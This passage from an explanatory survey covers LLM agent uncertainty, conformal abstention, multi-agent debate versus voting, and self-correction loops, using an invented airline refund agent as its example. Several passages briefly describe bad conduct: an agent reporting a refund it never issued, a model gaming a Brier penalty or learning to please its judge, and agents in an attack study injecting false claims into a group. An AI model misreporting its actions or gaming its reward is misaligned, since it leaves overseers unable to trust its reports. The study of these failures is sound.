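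Phillips and colleagues observed such a floor with an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model on biomedical questions, where entropy-based scores could not bring the error rate down to 15% at any useful coverage. When they tuned the threshold for a stricter target on one set of questions, the error rate on new questions was well above that target. Adding the probe lowered the floor and brought the results closer to the targets. The combination helped on most of their tests but was unreliable on the hardest medical questions, where the probe was difficult to calibrate. They tested only small models and short answers.

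### Conformal abstention

Choosing a threshold by trial on old questions gives no assurance about new ones. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, add a guarantee. Their system samples several answers, has the model judge how many of them match, and abstains when the count is below a threshold *λ*. To set *λ*, they use *n* calibration questions with known answers and choose the smallest value for which

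(*n*/(*n* + 1)) × *L*(*λ*) + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

Here *L*(*λ*) is the share of calibration questions that the system answers wrongly at that threshold, and *α* is the highest error rate the builder will accept. With 499 calibration questions and *α* at 5%, the condition allows at most 24 wrong answers. Adding 1/(*n* + 1) amounts to counting the next question as an error.

The guarantee limits the expected share of new questions answered wrongly to *α*, counting all questions, including those on which the system abstains. The filter above answers 6% of all questions wrongly, but 7.7% of the answers it releases are wrong. A system that answers only 20% of questions could meet a 5% limit with a quarter of its answers wrong, and one that never answers meets any limit. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a threshold whose error rate exceeds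 *α*. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe stricter versions that hold with high probability but require a larger safety margin.

All this assumes that the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent questions from one unchanging source satisfy this, but the steps of an agent's task do not. What the agent sees at step ten depends on what it did at step nine, and one false statement can change every later question it faces. Other agents' messages can also change how a model scores the same question. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) tested sets of candidate answers built to include the right one 90% of the time. After the models read unanimous wrong answers from peers, the sets included the right answer only 74% of the time.

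Valid error guarantees for single steps give only a weak guarantee for a whole task. If each of 20 steps has at most a 1% chance of error, the guarantee for the task is only that the chance of any error is at most 20%. A builder can instead calibrate on complete tasks, which requires only that future complete tasks resemble those used for calibration. But if the threshold can stop the agent partway through a task, changing the threshold also changes the steps that follow, so the builder can't tell from records collected at one threshold how the agent would behave at another.

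### What an agent can be uncertain about

Lin and colleagues classify 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and agents by the source of the uncertainty, by how a method estimates or uses it, and by the stage of the agent's work at which the method applies. The source matters most to someone building an agent because different sources call for different responses.

| Source of uncertainty | In the refund case (invented) | Suitable response |
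|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity in the task | The passenger has two flights on Friday | Ask her which one she means |
| Gap in the model's knowledge | The agent does not know the current delay rule | Retrieve the policy, or pass the case to a person |
| Tools and environment | The flight record may be out of date | Query again, or check another source |
| Earlier steps | The agent has been treating the delay as a cancellation | Go back and plan again |
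| Other agents | Two agents repeat the same wrong rule | Weigh claims by their source and keep dissenting views |

Lin and colleagues classify papers by method and by the stage of an agent's work. Five kinds of method were first used on single answers: stated confidence, sampling, token probabilities, conformal and selective methods, and Bayesian or ensemble methods. Three more are specific to agents: combining uncertainty across steps, deciding when to abstain or defer, and training. The stages are planning, tool use, retrieval, memory, multi-step reasoning and work among several agents. The most common combination is sampling applied to retrieval, with 18 papers. They suggest that this is because retrieval tasks are short and often come with labeled answers.

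A single score does not show the differences in the table. If the ten sampled answers split 5/3/2, the agent may lack the rule, or it may have the rule but be unable to tell which flight the passenger means. The entropy is 1.03 nats in both cases, but searching the policy helps only if the rule is missing, and asking the passenger helps only if the flight is unclear.

An agent can choose a question by estimating how much each possible answer would reduce its uncertainty about what the user wants. One method in the survey picks the question with the largest expected reduction and asks it only if the gain exceeds the penalty for asking. If the two Friday flights are equally likely, the agent's uncertainty is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Asking "Which flight?" removes all of it, while asking about her seat might remove none. Asking her for the refund threshold would waste a turn, since she probably doesn't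 know it.

Uncertainty in tool results is harder to detect from inside the model. Suppose the agent is 95% sure of its answer provided that the flight record is current, and 10% of records are out of date. If an outdated record always leads to a wrong answer, the real probability of being right is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%. Sampling won't reveal the risk of an outdated record because every sample is based on the same record. The refund on the stranger's booking is a more extreme case. Once the booking system shows a refund, the model would probably report in all of ten samples that it went through.

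*Beyond Function Calling* (2026), which tests agents with unreliable tools, reports that current agents remain highly fragile under these conditions, though structured guidance and recovery strategies can substantially raise their success rates. Repeating a query helps when a fault is random, but not when an outdated database returns the same wrong record every time.

### Confidence in a step and in the whole task

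Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can give the wrong confidence for the whole task when the steps' outcomes are related. Lin and colleagues show this with a coin toss. Suppose a task has two steps that must both succeed, and the same fair toss decides both. If both succeed on heads, the task succeeds 50% of the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the task never succeeds. In both cases, 50% confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 25%.

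For two steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and correlation *ρ*,

probability that both succeed = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

At 90% each, this is 81% if the steps are independent, 85.5% if *ρ* is 0.5, and 90% if *ρ* is 1. The correct product uses the probability that each step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. (Both calculations assume that one failed step ruins the task, which isn't true of an agent that can retry.)

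Overconfidence in single steps makes the product of the step confidences too high, while successes that tend to occur together make it too low. When a model answered chains of four unrelated questions in one context, the effect of overconfidence was about 47 percentage points and the effect of dependence between steps was about 5. Dependence mattered more in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores through text commands. After 20 steps, the product of one model's actual step success rates was 49.0%, but 62.2% of its runs had no wrong step.

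### Checking forecasts while the agent works

A forecast of success is most useful before the task ends, so Lin and colleagues had agents state at every step the probability that the whole task would succeed. They compared each forecast with the outcome, calculated the usual calibration error over all the forecasts together, and added several safeguards.

One option is to report the signed gap, which is the average forecast minus the actual success rate, separately for early and late steps. Suppose an agent always forecasts a 70% chance of success. Half its forecasts come from early steps, where 85% of runs succeed, and half from late steps, where 55% succeed. The pooled gap is zero, although the agent's forecasts are 15 points too low at early steps and 15 points too high at late ones.

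Another safeguard is to compare the forecasts with a baseline that uses only the step number. Long runs often fail, so a monitor that lowers its estimate as time passes can score well without using anything else about the run. The baseline must not use the run's final length, which is unknown while the agent is working. In one of their tests, runs that ended after three steps succeeded 77.1% of the time and runs that reached the six-step limit only 13.3%, so the final length strongly predicts the outcome. The remaining safeguards are to report ranking and probability scores alongside calibration, and to calculate the margin of error by resampling whole runs, since all the forecasts in a run share one outcome.

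They applied this to 300 HotpotQA questions, which require an agent to combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, and to ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps.

| Test and model | Tasks that succeeded | Early gap (points) | Late gap (points) | Which ranked runs better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 65.7% | −9.6 | +28.6 | No clear difference |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7% | +24.5 | +60.8 | The agent's forecast |
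| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | −11.7 | +42.0 | The step number |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7% | +30.1 | +83.2 | The step number |

All four agents were heavily overconfident late in the task, when a warning was most needed, though Gemini's late result rests on only 13 forecasts. Llama's forecasts on ALFWorld had an AUROC of 0.293, so it tended to be more optimistic about the runs that failed. Correcting the scores with labeled data cut its calibration error to almost zero, but only by pushing nearly every forecast toward the same value. The corrected forecasts ranked runs no better than chance.

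On ALFWorld, both models' stated confidence in their next action was lower than their actual success rate at all 50 steps, but their forecasts for the whole task were far too high near the end. Testing one of these scores therefore doesn't show whether the other is accurate.

In ALFWorld runs with at least one wrong step, the first came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama, and both models stated around 85% confidence in that action. In about 60% of these runs the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, but only 10% of them succeeded for Qwen and 8% for Llama. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent undoing the error. The long tasks used small open models, so the results are weak evidence about the best current agents, but overconfidence late in a run also appeared in the larger models on the short task.

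### Comparing the scores on tool-using agents

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested which scores predict whether a finished task succeeded. They ran five models on four sets of tool-use tasks, including the airline tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to the benchmark that the refund case is modeled on. They ran each task three more times to compute the agreement scores.

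| Score | Extra work per task | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.63 |
| The model's assessment of its own run | One call | 0.69 |
| Agreement of final messages | Three runs, plus comparisons by a small model | 0.60 |
| Agreement of actions | Three runs | 0.71 |
| Agreement of outcomes, as another model judges them | Three runs and three calls | 0.69 |

These averages use the best version of each score for each model and set of tasks, which favors the kinds of score with many versions. Token probabilities were especially erratic. For one model on telecom tasks, averaging the probabilities across steps gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only the first step's value gave 0.23.

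Comparing final messages did worse than comparing actions, which makes sense because an agent can report a refund it never issued. But agreement about actions or outcomes, like semantic entropy, can miss failures that repeat across runs. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on only 11% of the telecom tasks, so most of its repeated runs failed too, and agreement about outcomes had an AUROC of 0.34. On the airline tasks, agreement about outcomes reached 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B, while the model's own assessment reached 0.36. The airline figures are rough because they come from 50 tasks with 13 failures, but the choice of score clearly needs testing on the agent and tasks it will be used for.

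Repeated runs also need a copy of the environment, because running the refund task three more times on the live system could pay the passenger four times. Bouchard and Chauhan scored only finished runs, so their results don't show whether stopping an agent on a low score would have helped.

Whether to stop depends on what stopping can still achieve. Lin and colleagues use a measure called intervention advantage, the expected value of intervening minus the expected value of carrying on. Take the earlier payoffs of 1 for a correct refund and −9 for a refund to a stranger, and suppose there is a 20% chance that the booking number is wrong. Carrying on is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1. If asking the passenger lowers the payoff by 0.2 but ensures a correct refund, asking first is worth 0.8, an advantage of 1.8. After an irreversible refund, asking can no longer change the outcome, so its advantage is −0.2.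 The risk of a wrong booking number is still 20%, so an agent that used only a risk threshold would make the same decision before and after the refund.

### Training a model to report its confidence

Developers can reward a model for stating its confidence honestly, instead of correcting the scores afterwards. A common choice is the Brier penalty, (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability *q*, the expected penalty is lowest at *c* = *q*. At *q* = 60%, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%. If this is the only score, a model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding a point for each right answer fixes this, because the expected reward for stating *c* = *q* is then *q*², which rises with the chance of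 being right.

Refusal training teaches a model to express its confidence in words. In R-tuning, one of the methods that Lin and colleagues describe, developers sort questions by whether the model already answers them correctly, then train it to add "sure" to its answers to the questions it got right and "unsure" to the rest. Because the sorting uses reference answers, a question that the model answers with the same false claim every time goes into the "unsure" group. A newer method for agents rewards abstaining on runs that would have failed and penalizes it on runs that would have succeeded.

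Training that rewards abstention, like the methods described under structured reasoning, lowers accuracy on answerable questions by a few points and reduces coverage somewhat. An agent may also learn to report less uncertainty without making fewer errors. Lin and colleagues say that nobody seems to have tested whether a smaller model trained to imitate an agent keeps the agent's calibration for whole tasks.

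### Changing the model's internal activity

Besides reading a model's internal activity with a probe, builders can change it while the model writes, a technique called activation steering. In a simple version, they record the activity for true and false statements, take the difference between the two averages, and add a multiple of it at chosen layers. This requires access to the model's internals but no retraining. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works. Of these, 48 concern internal activity, and 29 of those 48 date from 2026.

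Even if a direction predicts truth, pushing the model along it may not make its answers more accurate. The direction may also track something else, such as a confident style. Huang recommends controls such as paraphrases and matched statements with the labels reversed.

A related method changes the token probabilities instead, comparing the model's predictions with and without a document and favoring words that the document makes more likely. In one version, a word's score is its probability with the document, squared, divided by its probability without it. Suppose "refund" has a probability of 0.5 with the policy and 0.6 without it, while "credit" has 0.4 and 0.1. The model would normally choose "refund", but this method chooses "credit", which scores 1.6 against 0.42. This helps when an agent ignores the current policy, but if the document is out of date, the method makes the outdated answer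 more likely.

Huang argues that evaluators must measure faithfulness to the source, factual correctness, informativeness and coverage separately, whatever the intervention changes. Suppose steering a model's internal activity turns 700 right and 300 wrong answers into 600 right, 150 wrong and 250 abstentions. The share of questions answered wrongly has halved, but the agent has also lost 100 right answers and a quarter of its coverage. The fair comparison is with a filter on the original model that also withholds 250 answers. If that filter lets through fewer than 150 wrong answers, it works better than steering.

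## Having several models debate or check an answer

A model that repeats last year's refund rule in every sample looks confident on most of the scores above. A second model might give the current rule, or at least mark the first model's answer as wrong when shown it. Builders therefore sometimes have several agents answer the same question and then vote, debate or check one another's answers.

### The procedure and its choices

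Most debate systems work in four steps:

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. Each agent reads the others' answers and reasons.
3. Each agent keeps or revises its answer. The reading and revising may repeat for several rounds.
4. The most common answer wins, or an arbiter (another model or a person) reads the exchange and decides.

Without the second and third steps, this is plain majority voting.

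| Choice | Usual options | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Three to seven | More agents average out random slips, but each adds cost and more text for the others to read |
| Models | Copies of one model, or different models | Copies are simpler to run, while different models may make different mistakes |
| Rounds | One to five | Another round lets an agent answer an objection, but also gives a false claim another chance to spread |
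| Who reads whom | Everyone, a few neighbors, or one central agent | Fewer links use fewer tokens and slow the spread of errors |
| Who decides | A vote or an arbiter | A vote needs short answers that a program can compare, while an arbiter can handle long ones but makes mistakes too |
| Evidence | The same documents for all, or different ones | With the same documents, every agent can check every claim. With different ones, an agent can supply facts that the others lack |

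*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that most use one narrow design, in which every agent reads every other agent's full message and a vote decides the answer. Researchers adopted this design by convention rather than because systematic comparisons favored it.

### What a vote can gain

If three agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. All three are right 0.7³ = 34.3% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1% of the time. If the three always err together, the vote is right 70% of the time. If they give one shared answer to half the questions and answer the other half independently, it is right 74.2% of the time.

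The Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, describes the ideal case. It assumes two options and voters who are independent, equally able, and more often right than wrong (*Bridging Dependence*, 2026). Under these conditions, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as voters are added. Shared errors limit that accuracy. In the example with half the answers shared, even thousands of agents would be right only 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 100% = 85% of the time. Voting also lowers accuracy when voters are more often wrong than right. If three independent agents are each right 40% of the time on yes-or-no questions, their majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

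A common summary, which *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses, is the effective number of voters,

*N*ₑ = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*),

where *N* is the number of agents and *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' being right. At *ρ* = 0.5, three agents count as 1.5 and no number of agents counts as more than two. Real values can be much worse. For stock-market predictions by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.96, which makes the three models worth 1.03 voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, against 64.9% if they had been independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models that graded other models' output was worth about 2.2 votes and did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

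### Why models make the same mistakes

Developers train their models on much the same public text, so a misconception common online can end up in all of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the wrong answers would match 33% of the time. The overlap was larger for models from the same developer, and larger for more accurate models even when their developers differed. Some overlap would occur among any test-takers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but people's errors seem to overlap less. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while the usual range among human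 forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

Prompts can also link errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable link between one model's errors on different questions when each answer was sampled independently, but found one when the questions shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Shared documents are a more obvious cause. If three airline agents read last month's policy, they will agree on the old refund rule even if their models come from different companies.

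The same overlap weakens a simple cross-check, in which one model reviews another's answer. Suppose an agent gives 100 wrong answers, and the checking model would also be wrong on 50 of those questions. If the two models pick the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the checker approves 30 of the errors. Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used one model's answers as the key for grading others. This method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same developer. A checker that reads the current policy avoids this problem.

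### What happens when agents read each other's answers

Reading other answers can help an agent that misread the delay clause correct its answer, but it can also lead an agent that read the clause correctly to switch to a wrong one. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separates the influence of peers from agents' tendency to change their answers anyway. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered them alone. Of the answers that stayed the same, 29% changed to a peer's answer when the agent saw the others' choices without their reasons.

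Models that debate can change a right answer to a wrong one. *SLMJury* (2026) tested copies of a small model that graded answers. When the copies disagreed at first, the one that was right switched to its peers' wrong grade in 35–40% of cases. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that telling agents they would earn a payoff for correct answers did not significantly reduce changes from right to wrong.

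A formula from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a method for comparing groups of agents with single ones, shows when a round of debate helps. Let *a* be the chance that a wrong agent becomes right during the round, *b* the chance that a right agent becomes wrong, and *p* the agents' average accuracy beforehand. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*) × *a* − *p* × *b*,

which is negative when *p* is above *a*/(*a* + *b*). With invented values of 30% for *a* and 10% for *b*, the threshold is 75%. Agents that start at 70% gain two points, and agents that start at 90% lose six, because they have few errors to correct and many right answers to spoil. The formula treats *a* and *b* as constant, whereas in practice they probably depend on how many peers are right.

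*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) reports that in debates among 23 open models, agents went from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%, so debate improved the individual agents on balance. But voting on the agents' answers without any debate can improve accuracy just as much, and it works best when the agents err independently.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, explain why an exchange might add nothing. They model an agent's belief as a tally. Suppose the airline agent's tally is 7 for credit and 3 for a refund, so it answers "credit" 70% of the time, and it adds 1 for each answer it reads. A peer with the same tally writes "credit" 70% of the time, which raises the agent's belief to 8/11, and "refund" 30% of the time, which lowers it to 7/11. The average is

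0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 70%,

exactly where it began. (A process whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale.) Meanwhile the agents' answers become more alike, so a three-way vote that would have been right 78.4% of the time drifts toward 70%.

This model assumes that agents count answers and ignore the quality of the arguments, even though debate is supposed to help by adding good arguments. It therefore can't show that good arguments make no difference. But in the experiments, the agents' average accuracy barely changed from round to round, so the arguments seem to have had little net effect.

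Debate can also make agreement among models a less reliable sign that their answer is right. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama-3.1-8B debate MMLU-Pro questions, they ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of them, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

### Debate and voting at equal compute

Five agents that debate for three rounds make 15 calls and read one another's messages. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, such a debate used as many tokens as about 22 independent answers. Comparing it with a single answer therefore can't separate the effect of debating from the benefit of extra attempts.

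*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of debate with repeated sampling, using GPT-3.5 on seven sets of questions. No debate system reliably did better than repeated sampling with a vote, and the results depended heavily on the settings. In one system, a "devil" agent had to contradict the first agent, and the final answers were worse than the first agent's initial ones. After the team tuned how strongly the agents should agree, debate could outperform every other method they tested. Tuning the settings may therefore improve debate, but a builder would need labeled questions to do it.

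Later studies compared debate with voting more directly. Choi and colleagues took a vote among five agents before any debate, so the vote used less compute than the full debate. Ferreira and colleagues compared three agents debating for three rounds with a vote over nine independent answers.

| Models and tests | One answer | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, seven tests (Choi and colleagues) | 72.1% | 73.8% after two rounds, 70.5% after five | 76.9% |
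| Llama-3.1-8B, seven tests (Choi and colleagues) | 62.0% | 69.3% after two rounds, 67.6% after five | 72.4% |
| 23 open models, four tests (Ferreira and colleagues) | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote, mostly because the agents kept rereading one another's messages. Debate initially scored lower partly because long transcripts had filled some models' context windows, leaving no room for an answer, and the scoring program marked the blanks as wrong. Fixing this reduced debate's deficit from 1.8 points to 0.1 in one set of comparisons.

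Other tests at equal compute also found little difference in accuracy. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) compared the two methods at six budgets and found differences between −0.4 and +0.7 points, all within the margin of error. On MMLU-Pro, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's debate was 1.5 points less accurate than voting, with a 95% interval from −6.5 to +3.5. The same paper reanalyzes nine published studies of multi-agent systems. In 53 of the 123 results where a system beat a single answer, it did not beat a vote over several samples. Most of the nine studies were designed to scrutinize these systems, so the selection is probably biased against them.

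Choi and colleagues also tested a version of debate in which agents could never abandon a right answer. Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose to 82.9%, well above the vote's. Enforcing this rule requires knowing the right answers in advance. A practical substitute, in which agents keep any answer that matches the previous round's majority, reached only 75.2%.

*iMAD* (2025) proposes saving tokens by starting a debate only when it is likely to help, but that is difficult to predict. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) tried to predict it from three initial votes, and could identify questions where debate would do no harm but not those where it would help.

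### Right answers with invented reasons

Most of these tests score only the final answer, and a group can give invented reasons for a correct answer. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, checked the individual claims in the explanations. They compared a single agent with a panel, a debate and a layered group, using four models on three medical tasks. The groups had better task scores in 23 of 36 comparisons. The share of hallucinated claims changed clearly in only 12 comparisons. It fell in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in eight, spread across the other three models.

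Increasing the group size from three agents to seven made almost no difference. The choice of model for the final answer mattered much more. In a layered group of Llama-3.2-3B agents, replacing only the final writer with GPT-5.4-mini cut the share of claims that contradicted medical references from 14.8% to 4.4%. GPT-5.4-mini alone had a rate of 4.2%, so the other agents provided no measurable benefit on this measure. The agents could not search or call tools, and a group that could check its claims might do better.

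### How a false claim spreads

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, models false claims in a group much as epidemiologists model an infection. The chance that one agent adopts another's claim is

*σ*(*β*₁*c* − *β*₂*D* + *β*₃*S*),

where *c* is the source's confidence, *D* is the disagreement between the two agents, *S* is the strength of their connection in the network, and the *β*s are weights. The function *σ* turns the sum into a probability. The agents' hallucination rates in the next round are then *H*ₜ₊₁ = *PH*ₜ + *ε*, where the matrix *P* holds each agent's influence on each other agent and *ε* stands for new errors.

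Suppose each of three agents takes on 40% of the error rate of each of the other two. Each round then multiplies the old errors by 0.8, so about half remain after three rounds. If the share is 60%, the multiplier is 1.2, and errors grow by 73% after three rounds. Jamshidi calls the average of these multipliers the reproduction number. Errors die out when it is below 1 and spread when it is above 1.

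In the experiments, six agents based on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. The attacks either made one or two agents inject false claims or biased the verifier toward accepting them. The defense gives less weight to agents with high hallucination rates, checks claims with an external verifier, and disconnects any agent whose hallucination rate exceeds 20%.

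| Six agents under attack | Hallucinated claims | Last round's rate divided by first round's |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 11.8% | 1.34 |
| Disconnecting agents only | 10.4% | 1.26 |
| Lower weights only | 9.7% | 1.23 |
| Verifier only | 8.9% | 1.18 |
| All three | 7.2% | 1.08 |

The rate also depended on how the agents were connected. Without the defense, it was 9.1% when the agents formed a ring and 13.9% when a few hubs connected most of them. It also rose with the number of rounds, from 8.2% after one to 16.1% after ten. The defense depends on a good verifier. With 30% of the verifier's decisions made unreliable, the rate returned to 11.9%.

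The main reported reduction in the hallucination rate, 39% (from 11.8% to 7.2%), applies to groups under attack. Without an attack, one table gives a rate of 1.8% and another gives 0.6%, and neither shows it growing over the rounds. The paper also gives both 7.2% and 8.1% for the full defense. In the published algorithm, the adoption formula determines which messages an agent receives, so the spread comes partly from the experiment's rules and not only from the models' behavior.

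Some features of the study resemble deployed systems. A coordinating agent that relays messages among specialists is a hub, and a malicious web page can inject a false claim. But the study's agents answered factual questions over a fixed network and took no actions. An airline agent could check another agent's claim against the booking database, which would stop some errors. It could also act on the claim before checking it and leave a record that appears to confirm it, as with the refund on the stranger's booking.

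### Where exchanging arguments can help

Different models correct one another more often than copies of one model do. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, while copies of one model overturned 42.9%. But on average, a vote over nine answers from the same three models was one percentage point more accurate than their debate. A builder with access to several models therefore has good reason to combine their answers by vote and less reason to add a debate.

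Debate may fail partly because of the instructions agents are given. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that agents will mislead if told to win and drop useful objections if told to agree. They instead tell agents to help one another with informative, truthful messages. This method consistently outperformed earlier debate methods at detecting errors, across pairs of different models.

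Debate has a clearer advantage when agents hold different evidence. If one airline agent has the flight record and another has the refund policy, neither can work out the $240 credit alone, and voting doesn't combine their records. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with five copies of Llama-3.1-8B that had to choose among four candidates. The facts they all saw favored a wrong candidate, while the facts divided among them favored the right one. Debate found the right candidate 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote that used nearly as many tokens. But random guessing would have scored 25%, and one copy that saw all the facts scored 92.5% with a small fraction of the tokens. The agents mentioned all their private facts in only 6% of cases. Stronger models may share more, but when all the evidence fits in one context, giving it to one agent is simpler. Separate agents make more sense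 when the evidence doesn't fit or when privacy rules keep the records apart.

An arbiter can also lack evidence that the debaters have. Ferreira and colleagues note that earlier research on overseeing strong models with weaker ones found debate's clearest gains in such cases. Quotations help because a program can check them against the document. An agent that claims a refund is due after a two-hour delay would have to quote a clause that doesn't exist. It could still quote the real clause about cancelled flights, but its opponent can point out that the flight was only delayed.

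Checking each proposed change can also raise the accuracy above which debate hurts. In the earlier example, wrong agents became right 30% of the time and right agents became wrong 10% of the time, so debate hurt any group that was more than 75% accurate. If a verifier allows 90% of the corrections and 10% of the new errors, those rates become 27% and 1%, and the threshold rises to 27/28, or about 96%. A plain vote would benefit from the same verifier, so a fair comparison has to give the verifier to both methods.

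## Correcting errors through feedback

An agent can get feedback from a verifier that approves or rejects each change, a review of its own answer, an error message or a user's objection. Its developers can also later train the model on outputs that someone has judged. These kinds of feedback differ mainly in the new information they provide.

| Loop | New information | Steps | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
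| Self-review | None | The agent answers, criticizes its answer and revises it | It approves its own error |
| Tool and test results | What happened when the agent acted | The agent acts, reads the result, and tries again or reports | It treats an empty or failed result as success |
| Outside verifier | Evidence the agent lacked or ignored | A separate model, program or person checks a draft, and the agent repairs what it flags | The verifier accepts a confident false claim |
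| User's correction | The user's facts and wishes | The user objects, and the agent checks the objection and then revises or explains | The agent yields to a mistaken user |
| Training on judged outputs | A judge's scores | The model writes several outputs, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely | The model learns to please the judge |

### What repeated correction can achieve

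Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong. A reviewer flags a share *d* of the wrong answers, and the agent repairs a share *r* of those. The reviewer also flags a share *f* of the sound answers by mistake, and the agent damages a share *m* of those. After one round,

next error rate = *e*(1 − *dr*) + (1 − *e*)*fm*.

Take invented values of *d* = 0.6, *r* = 0.5, *f* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.2. An error rate of 20% falls to 15.6% after one round, 12.6% after two and 10.6% after three. It stops falling when each round creates as many errors as it repairs, which happens at

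*fm*/(*fm* + *dr*) = 0.02/0.32 = 6.25%.

An agent that starts below this level gets worse. With the same values, an error rate of 3% rises to 4.0% after one round. (The debate formula in the previous section works the same way, with *dr* as the chance that a wrong agent becomes right and *fm* as the chance of the reverse.)

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same recursion and tested it on eight models, which re-answered the same questions for five rounds. The accuracy curve they predicted from a single round fitted the results closely, and accuracy approached the predicted limit without passing it. When they added a verifier that knew the right answers, so that the models never changed a correct answer to a wrong one, accuracy converged to 100%.

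The floor is usually higher than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that every remaining error has the same chance of being caught in each round. An agent that believes in a two-hour refund rule will probably still believe in it at the next review. Suppose the reviewer always flags 60% of the original errors and never the other 40%. The first round again ends at 15.6%, but 8 of the original 20 percentage points can never be repaired. The rate then settles at about 11.5%, even if the reviewer can spot every newly created error. A test with only one round of correction would not distinguish this case from the one the formula assumes.

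### Reviewing an answer without new information

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, summarize the mixed results of earlier research on self-correction. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their answers on reasoning tasks without outside feedback. Kamoi and colleagues argued in a 2024 survey that impractical setups and unfair evaluations had led researchers to overstate the benefits. Some of the reported gains had depended on an answer key, which an agent at work doesn't have. If a program consults the key and requests a revision only when the answer is wrong, correct answers are never revised and *f* is zero.

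In their own experiments, five models revised their answers without tools or outside feedback. The results depended heavily on how easily a model could check its work. One test used SAT problems, in which a model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. Solutions to these problems are hard to find but easy to check. The other tests in the table used multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions.

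| Model and test | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.75% | 13.25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% | 13.5% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, SAT | 60.7% | 82.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, BBEH | 42.0% | 47.75% | 15.5% | 9.75% |
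| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, HLE | 16.5% | 23.5% | 15.5% | 8.5% |

The last two columns are shares of all questions. On HLE, Flash Lite changed about half of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose because it started with five times as many wrong answers as right ones. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a vote over several fresh answers, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation rather than the review.

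Similarly, if the delay clause is in its context, the airline agent can check that four hours is less than five, but it can't check an invented booking number this way.

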